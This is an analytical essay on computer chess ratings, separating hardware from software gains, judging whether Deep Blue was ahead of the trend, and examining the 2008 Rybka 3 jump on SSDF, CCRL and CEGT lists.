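| Thompson and colleagues | 1957–2019 | Ratings and computing power across programs | 88% |
| Grace | About four decades to 2013 | Total gain and rough estimates of the effect of hardware | About half |
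| Hippke | 2013–2021 | Gain from eightfold hardware as a share of the software gap | 30–50% |
| Hippke's figures, with both gains added together | 2013–2021 | Gain from hardware as a share of the total | 23–33% |

Part of the difference is real, because most of the period from 1957 to 2019 came before engines reached the stage where extra speed adds less strength. The early programs were weak enough to gain several hundred points from a tenfold increase in speed. By 2013 Stockfish was examining millions of positions per move. The computers also differ, since the long series includes mainframes and supercomputers, while Hippke compared desktop processors that cost less than $1,000.

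The estimates also measure different things. The 88% describes how closely ratings followed computing power when everything else was free to change, so it includes the effect of software that improved at the same pace or that programmers adapted to bigger machines. Hippke's tests measure how strong an old program could have been on new hardware if nobody had improved it. The 88% is some evidence about whether computer chess would have progressed without faster computers, but it is far too high as an estimate of what a faster computer does for an existing program.

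Grace's estimate of about half is reasonable for the record as a whole, though she called the evidence very noisy. But the balance shifted from mostly hardware when programs were weak to mostly software in the last decade or so.

Even a perfect experiment couldn't completely separate the effects of hardware and software, because programmers need computers to improve their programs. Schröder says that from about 2011 programmers began to test each change in 10,000 to 20,000 very fast games, because smaller samples had misled them. In his simulation, two identical engines could finish 5,000 games with a score of 51.1% to 48.9%, which a programmer might mistake for an improvement of 7 rating points. At 15 seconds a game, 20,000 games take about three and a half days on one processor. They would take almost a year on a processor a hundred times slower. Some of the gain that experiments credit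 to software therefore came from faster hardware in the developers' homes and test networks.

### What buying hardware can do, and what a new method can do

A team can make its engine stronger by running it on a bigger computer. According to the line that Thompson, Ge and Manso fitted, using ten times as much computing power as was normal for the time would add 242 points, or 6.4 years of progress at their average rate. Using a hundred times as much would put the team 12.9 years ahead, beyond AI Impacts' threshold for a large discontinuity. But if half of the line's slope came from software, the hundredfold increase would put it only 6.4 years ahead.

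Buying more computing power adds the most strength to an engine that searches few positions. On Hippke's curve, a 16-fold increase from 17,000 positions per move adds 591 rating points to Stockfish 8, while the same increase from 1.1 million adds 97. Schröder's figures for slow games would put the second gain closer to 190, which is still only a third of the first. Spending on hardware could therefore have produced a big jump much more easily in the early decades than it could today. Deep Blue, which examined 200 million positions a second, is the obvious candidate for such a jump.

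A hardware lead also shrinks as competitors' computers get faster. If their computing power grows by 38% a year, they match a tenfold advantage in about seven years without inventing anything.

A new method raises playing strength at every level of computing power, and may also change how much strength extra computing power adds. Heavier pruning did both, since it let engines search deeper on any given computer and gain more from a faster one. The gain is available immediately on computers people already own, so strength can rise suddenly across many computers, which a single large hardware purchase doesn't make possible.

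Most software changes are much smaller than that. In the Stockfish team's own tests, version 16 gained up to 50 points over version 15, and Stockfish 17.1 gained up to 20 over its predecessor in 2025. If those tests inflate the gains as much as they did between versions 3 and 13, the true gains are closer to 30 and 12 points. Regular improvements of this size would look smooth on a yearly chart, even though each one arrives on a single day.

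Gains from hardware are easier to predict than gains from software, at least in principle, because nobody can extrapolate the effect of a method that hasn't been invented yet. The Deep Blue team planned its machine on the assumption that every tenfold increase in speed would add 200 rating points. Experts still disagreed sharply about hardware. While the Deep Thought team was projecting a rating of 3400, Berliner's group concluded that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not produce a world champion in the foreseeable future.

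Testers can find out afterwards whether hardware or software caused a jump by running the old and new engines on the same computer. If the gap in strength disappears, the hardware caused it, and if most of the gap remains, the software did. SSDF's 2008 jump needs this check because it coincided with a change of computer.

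## Whether Deep Blue was ahead of the trend

Deep Blue was probably about 450 Elo points stronger than the best PC program of 1997, or about eight years ahead at the PC programs' usual rate of progress. But its speed more than accounts for that lead, and its forerunner Deep Thought was already far ahead of the programs on sale in 1988.

### The machine and its forerunners

Feng-hsiung Hsu started the project in 1985, as a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, by designing a chip that generated chess moves. He and other students built it into a machine called ChipTest, using parts worth at most $1,000. Its successor, Deep Thought, began with about $5,000 from Hsu's adviser (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, *A Grandmaster Chess Machine*, 1990). In 1988, Deep Thought became the first machine to beat a grandmaster in tournament play. Hsu and two colleagues then moved to IBM, where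 the team built Deep Thought 2 and two versions of Deep Blue.

The speeds in the table come from *Searching for Deep Blue* (Halfhill, 1997), and the other details come from *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001), the builders' own account of the machine.

| Year | Machine | Chess processors | Positions per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | ChipTest | 1 | 500,000 |
| 1988 | Deep Thought | 2 | 720,000 |
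| 1991 | Deep Thought 2 | up to 24 | 6–7 million |
| 1996 | Deep Blue, first version | 216 | 50–100 million |
| 1997 | Deep Blue, second version | 480 | 100–200 million |

Halfhill's series starts at 50,000 positions a second in 1985, so the team's machines became 4,000 times faster in twelve years, which is a doubling every year.

The 1997 Deep Blue was an IBM supercomputer with 30 general-purpose processors, each controlling 16 chess chips. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips*, describes how the processors and chips divided a typical 12-ply search. One processor searched the first four plies, all 30 processors searched the next four, and the chips searched the last four. The chips examined more than 99% of the positions. Each chip could search 2 to 2.5 million positions a second, so the whole machine had a theoretical maximum of about a billion. In practice it sustained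 about 200 million, and it averaged 126 million in the longer searches of the 1997 match.

In three minutes, Deep Blue searched every line to an average of 12.2 plies and followed some forcing lines to about 40. The program gave a line credit when a player had only one good reply, and searched the line more deeply once it had enough credit. It kept separate credit for the two players, because otherwise the search could grow without limit. These extensions reduced the ordinary search depth by about two plies. The team left out null-move pruning, one of the two techniques behind much of the later gain from software, because they found the early research on it unconvincing.

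Deep Blue's evaluation function was unusually detailed, with about 8,000 adjustable features covering king safety, pinned pieces, passed pawns and more. Adding features slows an ordinary program down, so its programmers have to decide whether each one is worth the time. Deep Blue's chips calculated the features in hardware, which largely avoided the slowdown, but the team couldn't add a new feature without making a new chip.

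### From defeat in 1996 to victory in 1997

Kasparov beat the first version of Deep Blue 4–2 in February 1996. The score was level after four games, but according to Hsu, Kasparov had by then found the machine's weaknesses, and he won the last two easily. For the rematch the team redesigned the chip, raised the number of evaluation features from about 6,400 to over 8,000, and more than doubled the number of chips. They also changed the weights of some features between games. Deep Blue won the rematch 3.5–2.5 in May 1997.

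Halfhill attributed Deep Blue's improvement to its doubled speed. But its builders considered the search good enough after 1996 and spent most of their time on the evaluation function. Their rule of thumb, quoted by Thompson and colleagues, was that ten times the speed adds 200 Elo points, so a doubling adds 60. Deep Blue's score against Kasparov rose from 2 points out of 6 to 3.5, which corresponds to a gain of 179 Elo points. On these figures, faster search explains about a third of the improvement.

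However, the difference between the two scores is little more than one standard error, so the matches are only weak evidence that the second version was stronger, and they can't show whether speed or chess knowledge mattered more.

### How strong Deep Blue was

Deep Blue's score of 3.5 out of 6 corresponds to a rating lead of 58 points over Kasparov. Kasparov was rated about 2815, so Hsu put Deep Blue's performance at about 2875, but he warned that six games were too few to take the figure seriously.

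Deep Blue won two games against Kasparov, lost one and drew three. Treating those games as a random sample gives a 95% range for Deep Blue's rating from about 160 points below Kasparov's to 350 above it, or from 2655 to 3165. The score alone gives only about a 70% chance that Deep Blue was the stronger player, though AI Impacts says the match marked when chess AI became superhuman.

Regan estimated Deep Blue's strength from the quality of its moves instead of its results. He compared the moves with the choices of a later engine, Rybka 3, using a model based on thousands of human games. This gave ratings of 2850 ± 190 for the 1997 match and 2915 ± 200 for the 1996 match, which Deep Blue lost. These estimates agree well with the match score, though they measure accuracy more than the difficulty of the problems a player sets an opponent.

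Regan's method also rated Kasparov's play in the 1997 match at 2585 ± 260. If he played that far below his rating, Deep Blue's 58% score against him implies a strength of only about 2640. But Deep Blue may have caused some of his mistakes by creating difficult positions, and a bad match for Kasparov would not explain the quality of Deep Blue's moves.

Games played by a smaller version are evidence against the lowest estimates of Deep Blue's strength. Deep Blue Jr., which ran on a single workstation, scored better than three to one against the grandmasters working on the project. Their ratings averaged in the high 2500s, so Hsu put Deep Blue Jr. above 2700. Before the rematch, it also beat two outside grandmasters, Larry Christiansen and Michael Rohde, 1.5–0.5 each. The full machine was much faster, so it was probably stronger.

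Hippke rated Deep Blue at 2900 in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, but called this choice a bit arbitrary. It was based on little more than Kasparov's rating and Deep Blue's narrow win over him. Charts that show Deep Blue as a single point therefore make its strength look much more certain than it is.

### The distance from PC programs

Hiarcs 6.0 led SSDF's list at the end of 1997 with a rating of 2418. The next table compares that rating with the estimates for Deep Blue. The last column shows what AI Impacts' method would give if Deep Blue had been on the list, using the past rate of 58.8 points a year and the 1996 leader's rating of 2337.

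| Source of estimate | Deep Blue's rating | Lead over Hiarcs 6.0 | Discontinuity in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 match | 2875 | 457 | 8.1 |
| Low end of the match's range | 2655 | 237 | 4.4 |
| High end of the match's range | 3165 | 747 | 13.1 |
| Regan's analysis of moves | 2850 | 432 | 7.7 |
| Hippke's marker | 2900 | 482 | 8.6 |

By the central estimates, Deep Blue was a bigger jump than the one in 2008 but fell short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. The range estimated from the match extends well past ten years, so we can't rule out a large discontinuity.

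These figures assume that SSDF's ratings are comparable with human ones, which is doubtful. Judging by Genius 3.0, the ratings in SSDF (1995) were 126 points higher than on the later scale used here. On the older scale, Deep Blue's lead over Hiarcs is about 330 points instead of 457, and the discontinuity is 6.0 years instead of 8.1.

The lower scale fits the results against human players better. In Sonas's data, the top computers performed at 2444 against humans in 1995–1997, 431 points below Deep Blue's performance against Kasparov. Both figures come from games against humans, so the comparison does not depend on SSDF's scale. A lead of 400 to 500 points is therefore a reasonable central estimate.

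In early 1997 the team also tested a single chess chip against two of the top commercial PC programs. A hardware fault and a reduced clock speed held the chip to 7% to 14% of its normal speed, but it won all ten games. The team then played another 30 games with a single chip or Deep Blue Jr., bringing the overall score to 38 out of 40. Hsu calculated a lead of 300 to 500 rating points, depending on the formula.

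He didn't believe that this lead reflected real strength, because his machines had repeatedly exploited the same positional weaknesses in the PC programs. But SSDF also based its ratings on games between engines. If the opponents were about as strong as SSDF's 1996 leader, these results imply ratings of roughly 2640 to 2840 for the smaller machines. The full Deep Blue was at least 50 times as fast as a single chip, so it could well have passed the 2984 needed for a ten-year discontinuity on a list like this. Its lead over PC programs was probably larger when measured by games between machines than by games against people.

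### Whether speed explains the lead

To test whether Deep Blue was unusually good for its computing power, we need to know how many positions a PC program searched per second. Hsu wrote that the slowed chip searched about as fast as the fastest commercial program on a 180 MHz Pentium Pro. Based on the chip's normal speed, that works out to 140,000 to 350,000 positions a second. Halfhill gives a much lower figure, 15,000 to 20,000, for Chessmaster 5000, another leading program.

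| PC program | Deep Blue's advantage in speed | Lead predicted by the builders' rule |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest program, from Hsu's comparison | 360–1,430 times | 510–630 points |
| Chessmaster 5000 | 6,300–13,300 times | 760–825 points |

The ranges allow for Deep Blue searching either 126 million or 200 million positions a second. Hsu's comparison is more relevant because it concerns the fastest programs, and we want to compare Deep Blue with the programs at the top of SSDF's list. Even by that comparison, the predicted lead is larger than the 400 to 500 points Deep Blue seems to have had. Deep Blue was therefore no better than expected for its speed, and may have been somewhat worse.

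Three things could plausibly explain a shortfall. Regan notes that chess programs don't get the full benefit of extra processors. Deep Blue's chips also lacked the table of already scored positions that ordinary programs use. Finally, the gain from each increase in speed shrinks as engines get stronger, so a rule that assumes a constant gain of 200 points probably gives too high a figure for the strongest engines.

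The slowed chip's ten wins, however, suggest that the evaluation function contributed a lot. The chip searched no faster than its opponents, yet Hsu calculated with about 95% confidence that it was at least 200 points stronger.

But Deep Blue's chip did far more computation per position than a PC did. Hsu estimated that an ordinary computer would need up to 40,000 instructions to do the same work on each position. At that rate, even the slowed chip did the equivalent of 6 to 14 billion instructions a second. Halfhill's figures for a 300 MHz Pentium II, a newer and faster chip than the Pentium Pro, imply a maximum of 0.9 billion. The slowed chip therefore had roughly 6 to 16 times the computing power of a good PC, which is worth 160 to 240 points by the builders' rule. That could explain most of its advantage even if its software was no better.

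The same adjustment increases the full machine's advantage. *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (Moravec, 1998) equates Deep Blue's chess processing with a general-purpose computer running 3 trillion instructions a second, and Hsu's figures imply 8 trillion. Either rate is thousands of times a PC's, which predicts a lead of at least 700 points. Deep Blue therefore looks even less exceptional for its hardware when measured by computation instead of positions.

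### The lead that already existed in 1988

The eight-year jump also depends on comparing Deep Blue with commercial programs. SSDF's list leaves out research machines, the best of which had been stronger than commercial programs for years. Over 25 games in 1988, Deep Thought performed at a rating of over 2650 on the US scale. SSDF thought US ratings were 150 points higher than Swedish ones, so this equals about 2500 on the Swedish scale, when the top program on SSDF's list was rated 1993. Deep Thought therefore led commercial programs by about 500 points, as much as Deep Blue did nine years later.

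That figure may overstate Deep Thought's strength, since its official US rating in 1990 was lower, at 2552. The official rating included games from before August 1988, when the machine was slower. It would still put Deep Thought about 260 points above the leader of SSDF's list at the end of 1990.

Progress looks much steadier when the special-purpose machines are compared with one another. For this comparison, Deep Blue's rating of 2875 converts to about 3025 on the US scale.

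| Year | Machine | Approximate US rating | Gain per year since the previous machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1983 | Belle | 2250 | |
| 1988 | Deep Thought | 2650 | 80 |
| 1997 | Deep Blue | 3025 | 42 |

Using Deep Thought's official 1990 rating instead gives rates of 43 and 68 points a year. Either way, the machines gained an average of 55 points a year from Belle to Deep Blue, slightly less than SSDF's leaders gained from 1984 to 1997. Rough ratings for three machines can't establish a trend, but they show no sign of a large jump in 1997.

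The builders' rule also fits this family of machines. Deep Blue was about 170 to 280 times as fast as Deep Thought, which by the rule should have added 445 to 490 points. Added to Deep Thought's official rating, this gives 3000 to 3040 for Deep Blue, a range that includes the estimate of 3025. If Deep Thought's rating is taken as 2650 instead, the prediction is about 100 points too high.

Regan's analysis of moves suggests an even smaller gain. Weighted by precision, the estimates for Deep Thought's seven events in 1988 and 1989 average about 2760, and those for Deep Blue's two matches with Kasparov average about 2880. Each average has a margin of error of over 100 points, so the true gain could have been much larger, or close to zero.

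The 1997 jump also shrinks if we count the first version of Deep Blue. Its score against Kasparov in 1996 corresponds to a rating of about 2695, if we give him the same rating in both years. If SSDF's list for 1996 had included that machine, the second version would have been only one year ahead of the trend in 1997. Most of the jump would have moved to 1996, and adding Deep Thought would move much of it to 1988.

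If there was a jump among research machines, 1988 is the better candidate. Deep Thought was then about 245 points above Hitech, which had a US rating of 2405 and came from the same university. At 50 points a year, that is about five years of progress. Deep Thought was a student project with a tiny budget, so large spending can't explain the gap. Hsu had fitted a move generator onto a single chip that ran about ten times as fast as Hitech's 64 chips.

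### Moravec's graph and the builders' forecast

In *Agony to ecstasy*, Moravec (1998) graphed the chess ratings of research machines. Ratings rose steadily from 800 in 1956 to over 2700 in 1997, while the number of move sequences the machines could explore grew ten-millionfold. That is about 46 points a year, or 270 for each tenfold increase in search. On this graph, Deep Blue continues a forty-year rise that depended mainly on hardware.

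Regan points out that Deep Blue falls well below the trend line. Moravec put Deep Thought 2 near 2700 with a search of 11 plies, and Deep Blue at only 2700 to 2750 with 13. At the old rate of 200 points per ply, the two extra plies should have brought Deep Blue to about 3100. Even at 2875 instead of Moravec's figure, it would be more than 200 points short. Part of this gap may come from mixing US and international ratings, but the graph does not support the idea that Deep Blue was ahead of the hardware trend.

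In 1990, Hsu and colleagues, who built Deep Blue, projected a rating of 3400, assuming the machine would search a billion positions a second. They thought it might beat the world champion as early as 1992. It did so in 1997, with a strength of about 3025 on the US scale. Around half of the shortfall in rating came from its lower speed. The rest suggests that extra speed added less strength than they had assumed, though the uncertainty in Deep Blue's rating is large enough to explain it.

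Deep Blue was a real jump for people watching commercial programs, and someone who followed only SSDF's list would have had no warning of a machine that strong in 1997. But anyone who knew its planned speed and Deep Thought's rating could have predicted its strength fairly well, and would have been more likely to guess too high than too low. The jump came from the amount of hardware that one company was willing to build, since each unit of computing power added no more strength than before.

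The trend partly reflects how much builders chose to spend. The Deep Blue team doubled its machines' speed every year, while computing power in the longer record of chess programs grew by 38% a year. Hsu wrote that IBM could have used the same chips to build a machine more than a hundred times faster than Deep Blue, since at least one supercomputer of the same type already had over 4,000 processors. By the builders' rule, that would have added another 400 rating points, or nearly seven years of progress on the SSDF list. Even if the actual gain had been half as large, IBM could have made the 1997 jump considerably bigger by spending more.

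## The jump between 2005 and 2008

About half of the 303-point rise on SSDF's list in 2008 came from a better program, Rybka 3. On the same computer, it was roughly 150 points stronger than the version of Rybka that had led the list a year earlier. Most of the rest came from SSDF's move to faster machines. The period's other software jump, a smaller one in 2006, also came from Rybka.

### From Fruit to Rybka 3

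In June 2005 the French programmer Fabien Letouzey released version 2.1 of his engine Fruit with its source code. Fruit finished second at the world computer championship that August, so anyone could study the code of an engine close to the best in the world. Letouzey sold the next versions without their code.

Fruit was barely stronger than the best engines before it. The 2020 list from Sandin and Haworth rates Fruit 2.2.1 at 2830 on a 1.2 GHz Athlon. Shredder 9, the commercial engine that led SSDF's list at the end of 2005, is rated 2812 on the same machine. Each rating has a margin of error of about 20 points, so the two were level.

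In June 2005, Hydra, a cluster of computers with reprogrammable chess chips, beat Michael Adams 5.5 to 0.5 in London. Adams was then one of the world's top ten players. Hydra searched about as many positions per second as Deep Blue but looked about 18 plies ahead, compared with Deep Blue's 12, partly because it used null-move pruning, which the Deep Blue team had left out.

Hydra's score of 5.5 out of 6 against Adams corresponds to a lead of 417 Elo points, which puts its performance at roughly 3150 on the human scale. Six games are too few to establish that rating. If 30% of games end in draws, a machine 40 points stronger than Adams would do this well about one time in forty. But if Hydra really was near 3150, a specially built machine was again several hundred points ahead of the programs on sale, as Deep Thought and Deep Blue had been. Like those machines, Hydra never appeared on the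 SSDF's list.

Vasik Rajlich released the first public version of Rybka in December 2005. According to the release notes, which the forum user ludicrous (2005) posted as *Rybka Read Me File*, he had started the engine as a part-time project in March 2003 and was now working on it full-time. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, the release was a sensation, and Rybka soon led the rating lists by a huge margin.

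The first version's lead was fairly small, though. Kryukov's *CCRL Blitz* lists Rybka 1.0 Beta at 2944 and Fruit 2.3 at 2873, a gap of 71 points, but this was the 64-bit version of Rybka, which had an advantage on newer processors. SSDF tested the beta only on an old 450 MHz machine, where it reached 2776 in 115 games. Fourteen other engines on the 2020 list played on both that machine and the Athlon, and they rated an average of 89 points higher on the Athlon. The beta would therefore have rated about 2865 there, 35 points above Fruit, with a margin of error of nearly 70.

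Rajlich widened the gap over the following months. On the Athlon, Rybka 1.2, the leader at the end of 2006, is rated 2908, and Rybka 2.3.1, the leader a year later, is rated 2923. Rybka 3, which the Chessprogramming wiki says Rajlich developed with Larry Kaufman, came out in August 2008 and reached 3072 on the Athlon.

### What was technically new

Fruit's code shows that its search combined null-move pruning with a form of late move reductions. The engine recorded how often each kind of move had refuted the opponent's play earlier in the search. If a move came late in the sorted list and had a poor record, the engine searched it one ply less deeply, then repeated the search at full depth if the move looked good.

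Fruit also gave every feature of a position two values, one for the middlegame and one for the endgame, and blended them according to how many pieces were left. Suppose the value of a king in the centre is −40 hundredths of a pawn when all the pieces are on the board and +20 when they are gone. Halfway between the two, the engine scores it at −10. An engine that switches from one set of values to the other can misjudge an exchange of pieces, because its score jumps at the switch even though the position has hardly changed. Other engines had used both ideas before, but Fruit combined them in short, readable code.

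Rybka is harder to assess because Rajlich kept its code private. (In 2011 the International Computer Games Association found that he had plagiarised Fruit and another engine, Crafty, as van den Herik, Plaat and colleagues recount.) The notes to the first beta give a "fully knowledgeable evaluation function" as a goal, and Kaufman, a very strong player, worked on that function for Rybka 3. This suggests chess knowledge contributed a good deal to the 2008 gain, but no published experiment separates its effect from that of changes in the search.

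The contribution of 64-bit code is easier to measure. A chessboard has 64 squares, so a program can store, for example, the positions of all the white pawns as a single 64-bit number, with one bit per square. A 64-bit processor can then handle the whole board in one operation. Unlike Fruit, Rybka worked this way. In October 2008 Schüle reported how much higher several engines rated on CEGT's list in their 64-bit versions than in their 32-bit versions, running on one processor.

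| Engine | Games | Gain from the 64-bit version |
|---|---|---|
| Zappa Mexico II | 300 | 84 |
| Rybka 3 | 642 | 54 |
| Glaurung 2.1 | 170 | 44 |
| Rybka 2.3.2a | 300 | 33 |
| Fruit 2.4 Beta A | 210 | 14 |
| Naum 3.1 | 170 | 5 |
| Deep Shredder 11 | 300 | −3 |
| Deep Sjeng 3.0 | 170 | −5 |

Most of these figures have margins of error of 30 points or more. Schüle thought Zappa gained so much because its 32-bit version was weak. For Rybka, 64-bit code helped but was not the main cause of the jump. On SSDF's Athlon, which could run only 32-bit programs, Rybka 3 was still about 150 points better than Rybka 2.3.1.

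Programmers disagreed at the time about whether software had improved much. In late 2008 Robert Hyatt, who wrote Crafty, argued on a programmers' forum that most of the gains had come from hardware. In *Hardware vs Software*, michiguel quotes posts from the exchange. Hyatt accepted null-move pruning and late move reductions as significant advances, but he had tested several other techniques by switching them off and found that each added very little. He challenged the others to name an important new idea since 1995.

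The ratings can be right even if nobody can name a single large improvement behind the jump. Removing one common rule, which searches deeper after a check, lowered Crafty's rating by only 20 to 30 points, and an engine can gain 150 points from half a dozen changes of that size. By then some programmers could also test such changes properly. Hyatt used two computer clusters to find out within an hour whether a change helped, and he said that many ideas that "sounded good" had turned out to make Crafty weaker. Uri Blass, another forum member, replied that Hyatt's tests could show only what had helped Crafty.

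### The jump on an unchanged computer

SSDF's Athlon provides the cleanest record of software progress in this period, because SSDF used it from 2001 and kept using it after buying faster machines. The table shows the engine that led SSDF's list at the end of each year, with its Athlon rating from the 2020 list. For 2005 it shows Fruit instead of Shredder 9, because Fruit's later rating is higher.

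| Year | Engine | Rating on the Athlon | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Chess Tiger 14 | 2716 | |
| 2002 | Deep Fritz 7 | 2764 | +48 |
| 2003 | Shredder 7.04 | 2796 | +32 |
| 2004 | Shredder 8 | 2800 | +4 |
| 2005 | Fruit 2.2.1 | 2830 | +30 |
| 2006 | Rybka 1.2 | 2908 | +78 |
| 2007 | Rybka 2.3.1 | 2923 | +15 |
| 2008 | Rybka 3 | 3072 | +149 |

Software alone added about 28 points a year from 2001 to 2005. The gain was similar on the older 450 MHz machine, where Fritz 6, the leader at the end of 2000, was rated 2614 and the Rybka beta was rated 2776, an increase of 32 points a year. From 2005 to 2008, the gain on the Athlon rose to 81 points a year.

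Rybka 3's gain of 149 points has a margin of error of about 40, because the program played only 372 games on the old machine. SSDF's earlier figures, which ChessBase published after 190 games, showed a similar gain of 141 points over Rybka 2.3.1. Rybka 3's rating was then 3066, third on the entire list and ahead of every rival on the new machines except Deep Fritz 11.

Direct games gave similar results. Blass cited two SSDF matches in which Rybka 3 ran on the Athlon (one core at 1.2 GHz) and its opponents on the new machine (four cores at 2.4 GHz). Rybka beat Deep Shredder 11 by 20–19 and drew 20–20 with Zappa Mexico II. The opponents had eight times as many processor cycles, though engines don't get the full benefit of extra cores. Since both opponents were also clearly stronger than Fruit on equal hardware, Blass concluded that three years of software progress had added more strength than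 a tenfold increase in speed.

The ratings support him. Rybka 3 was 242 points above Fruit on the Athlon. By SSDF's old rule of 70 points per doubling of computer speed, Fruit would need a computer about 11 times as fast, or 3.5 doublings, to gain that many points.

### Taking out SSDF's new machines

SSDF's new computer had twice the Athlon's clock speed, four times as many cores and, unlike the Athlon, a 64-bit operating system. According to Grace, the average engine gained 120 points from the change. The 2020 list confirms this. Thirteen engines on it played on both machines and gained between 88 and 147 points, with an average of 114, and Rybka 3 gained 122.

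Grace tried to divide the 120 points among the three changes, using CCRL's ratings of different versions of Rybka. She estimated 30 to 60 points for each doubling of the number of processors and about 30 for the 64-bit system, which leaves at most 30 for doubling the clock speed. She thought these numbers were close to the rules of thumb on chess forums, which are 60 points for doubling the speed and 40 for each doubling of the processors. But the forum figures add up to 140 points without counting the 64-bit system, which is somewhat too high.

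We can now account for the whole of SSDF's jump:

| Source of the gain | Points |
|---|---|
| Rybka 3 instead of Rybka 2.3.1, both on the Athlon | 149 |
| New machine instead of the Athlon, both with Rybka 3 | 122 |
| Difference between the ratings of 2008 and those of 2020 | 32 |
| Total | 303 |

The last row mostly reflects luck in Deep Rybka 3's first rating. Either of the two larger causes alone would have made the year exceptional. Without Rybka 3, Deep Fritz 11 would have led on the new machine, and the frontier would still have risen by 136 points, using the 2020 ratings. That is about as much as it gained in 1999, the best year since 1985.

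AI Impacts measured its four-year discontinuity against a trend that includes gains from two decades of faster computers. If we remove hardware from the jump to express the software gain in years, we should also remove it from the trend.

| Gain in 2008 | Points | Past rate, points a year | Discontinuity in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| As SSDF first published it | 303 | 56.7 | 4.3 |
| Less the average hardware gain of 120 | 183 | 56.7 | 2.2 |
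| Rybka 3 on the Athlon | 149 | 56.7 | 1.6 |
| Rybka 3 on the Athlon, trend on the Athlon from 2001 to 2007 | 149 | 34.5 | 3.3 |

The second and third rows make the jump look too small, because they compare gains from software alone with gains from software and hardware combined. The last row is the fairest comparison, though its trend covers only six years. Subtracting the gain from new hardware halves the jump in Elo but reduces it by only about a quarter when measured in years of normal progress, because software alone normally improved slowly.

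### CCRL and CEGT

CCRL and CEGT did not change their reference hardware in 2008, so they offer an independent check. Banks (2008) reported in *CCRL update (22nd August 2008)* that Rybka 3 was 150 points ahead of every rival with four processors and had a similar lead with one. It led by 200 points in games from shuffled starting positions, where memorised openings are no use, so a good opening book can't explain the jump.

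Rybka 3's lead over its rivals does not measure its gain over the previous version, which was already ahead of them. *CCRL update (15th May 2009)* (Banks, 2009) gives ratings for both Rybka 3 and the older Rybka 2.2n2. For CEGT, Schüle compared Rybka 3 with Rybka 2.3.2a, a slightly later version than the one SSDF had tested.

| List and conditions | Older version | Gain with Rybka 3 |
|---|---|---|
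| SSDF, Athlon, one processor | 2.3.1 | 149 |
| CCRL, 40 moves in 40 minutes, one processor | 2.2n2 | 162 |
| CCRL, 40 moves in 40 minutes, four processors | 2.2n2 | 122 |
| CEGT, 40 moves in 20 minutes, one processor, 32-bit | 2.3.2a | 77 |
| CEGT, 40 moves in 20 minutes, two processors | 2.3.2a | 104 |
| CEGT, 40 moves in 20 minutes, four processors | 2.3.2a | 99 |
| CEGT, 40 moves in 4 minutes, four processors | 2.3.2a | 163 |

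The gain appears in every row, but its size varies by a factor of two. CEGT's figure of 99 is based on only 100 games by Rybka 3, although the engine's rating had hardly changed after 538 games, when Schüle reported it as 3179. Part of the variation comes from the choice of older version, since a comparison with an earlier one includes more improvement. The speed of play may also matter. CEGT's fastest games showed the largest gain, but SSDF's games, the slowest of all, showed nearly as much. The gain was roughly 80 to 160 points, with a middle value of about 120.

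CCRL also records the earlier step. In May 2009 it rated Fruit 2.3.1 at 2884, Rybka 2.2n2 at 2996 and Rybka 3 at 3158, all on one processor. Rybka's first series of versions therefore gained 112 points over Fruit, and Rybka 3 added 162. Both Rybkas were 64-bit versions, and 64-bit code added 54 points to Rybka 3's rating. Without those points, the total gain over Fruit is 220, close to the 242 on SSDF's Athlon.

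### Whether the jump was an artefact

Grace compared the three lists in 2013 by collecting archived copies and plotting the top rating in each. On CCRL she found two large rises, in 2006 and 2008, and both came with new versions of Rybka. Twelve other changes in the leading program are barely visible on her graph. On SSDF she found a single jump, around the end of 2008, which coincided exactly with the new hardware but also with Rybka 3. Since CCRL and CEGT showed large jumps at about the same time without changing computers, she concluded that the new engine and the new hardware had each produced a jump.

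Hippke, by contrast, thought the jump was an artefact of SSDF's list. He said so when a reader of *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* asked why the ratings left the straight line after 2008, and he added that similar lists didn't have the jump. He named no lists, and the two most similar ones both have it. He would have been right if he had meant only the jump's size, because a chart that uses SSDF's ratings makes it about twice as large as it was on unchanged hardware. But Grace was right that there was a jump, and SSDF's own tests on the Athlon would have been enough to show it.

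Some of the other movements on Grace's graphs are artefacts. The top engines on CEGT's fast list all fell by around 200 points at the start of 2012, which can't be a loss of strength because the same programs were still available. She suspected a change of method. Banks told her that experiments with the rating calculation probably caused the later jumps on CCRL's list. A series made from old copies of a list mixes such changes with real progress, so a list that rates every engine in one calculation is safer.

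To show that software had improved, Grace compared Rybka 1.1, the best engine of early 2006, with Rybka 4.1 on equivalent hardware. She gives their ratings as 2892 and 3102 and the difference as 204, but those ratings differ by 210, so at least one of the three numbers must be wrong. The six-point discrepancy is well within the margin of error and doesn't affect her argument.

Her remark that "virtually all" of the progress since 2006 had come in one jump needs a bigger correction. It fits SSDF's list but not CCRL's, where she had found two jumps herself, and it leaves out much of what happened afterwards. *The grand unified rating list 2013-05-12* (Lejeune, 2013) pooled about 1.5 million games, mainly from CCRL and CEGT, and rated all the engines together.

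| 64-bit engine | One processor | Four processors |
|---|---|---|
| Rybka 3 | 3124 | 3198 |
| Rybka 4 | 3160 | 3241 |
| Houdini 1.5 | 3219 | 3290 |
| Houdini 3 | 3255 | 3347 |

Between Rybka 3 in 2008 and Houdini 3 in late 2012, the top rating rose by another 131 points on one processor and 149 on four. Rybka 3 alone had added about as much, but this gain took four years and several releases. Grace put Komodo CCT, the best single-processor engine on CCRL's main list, 256 points above Rybka 1.1, and Lejeune put it 98 points above Rybka 3. Combining the two lists gives only an approximate result, but it suggests that more than a third of the gain from Rybka 1.1 to Komodo CCT came after Rybka 3.

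SSDF's frontier gained only 3 points from 2008 to 2013, but on Lejeune's ratings software kept improving by 30 to 35 points a year, close to its pace before Rybka. SSDF's plateau was largely due to a gap in its testing, since its 2020 list includes no version of Houdini, the strongest engine of that period.

### One step, two steps or a faster period

The ratings fit two steps better than one. On the Athlon, the frontier gained 78 points in 2006, 15 in 2007 and 149 in 2008, and CCRL shows the same two rises. The second rise was larger and more sudden than the first, which built up over several versions. The original beta was probably only 20 to 40 points better than Fruit, excluding the benefit of 64-bit code.

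Rybka 3 came out more than a year after Rybka 2.3.1. Rajlich presumably improved the engine throughout that time, but the public received all of the gains on one day, so the strength of released engines jumped in 2008. His private versions may have improved more smoothly, with unusually fast progress over the whole three years.

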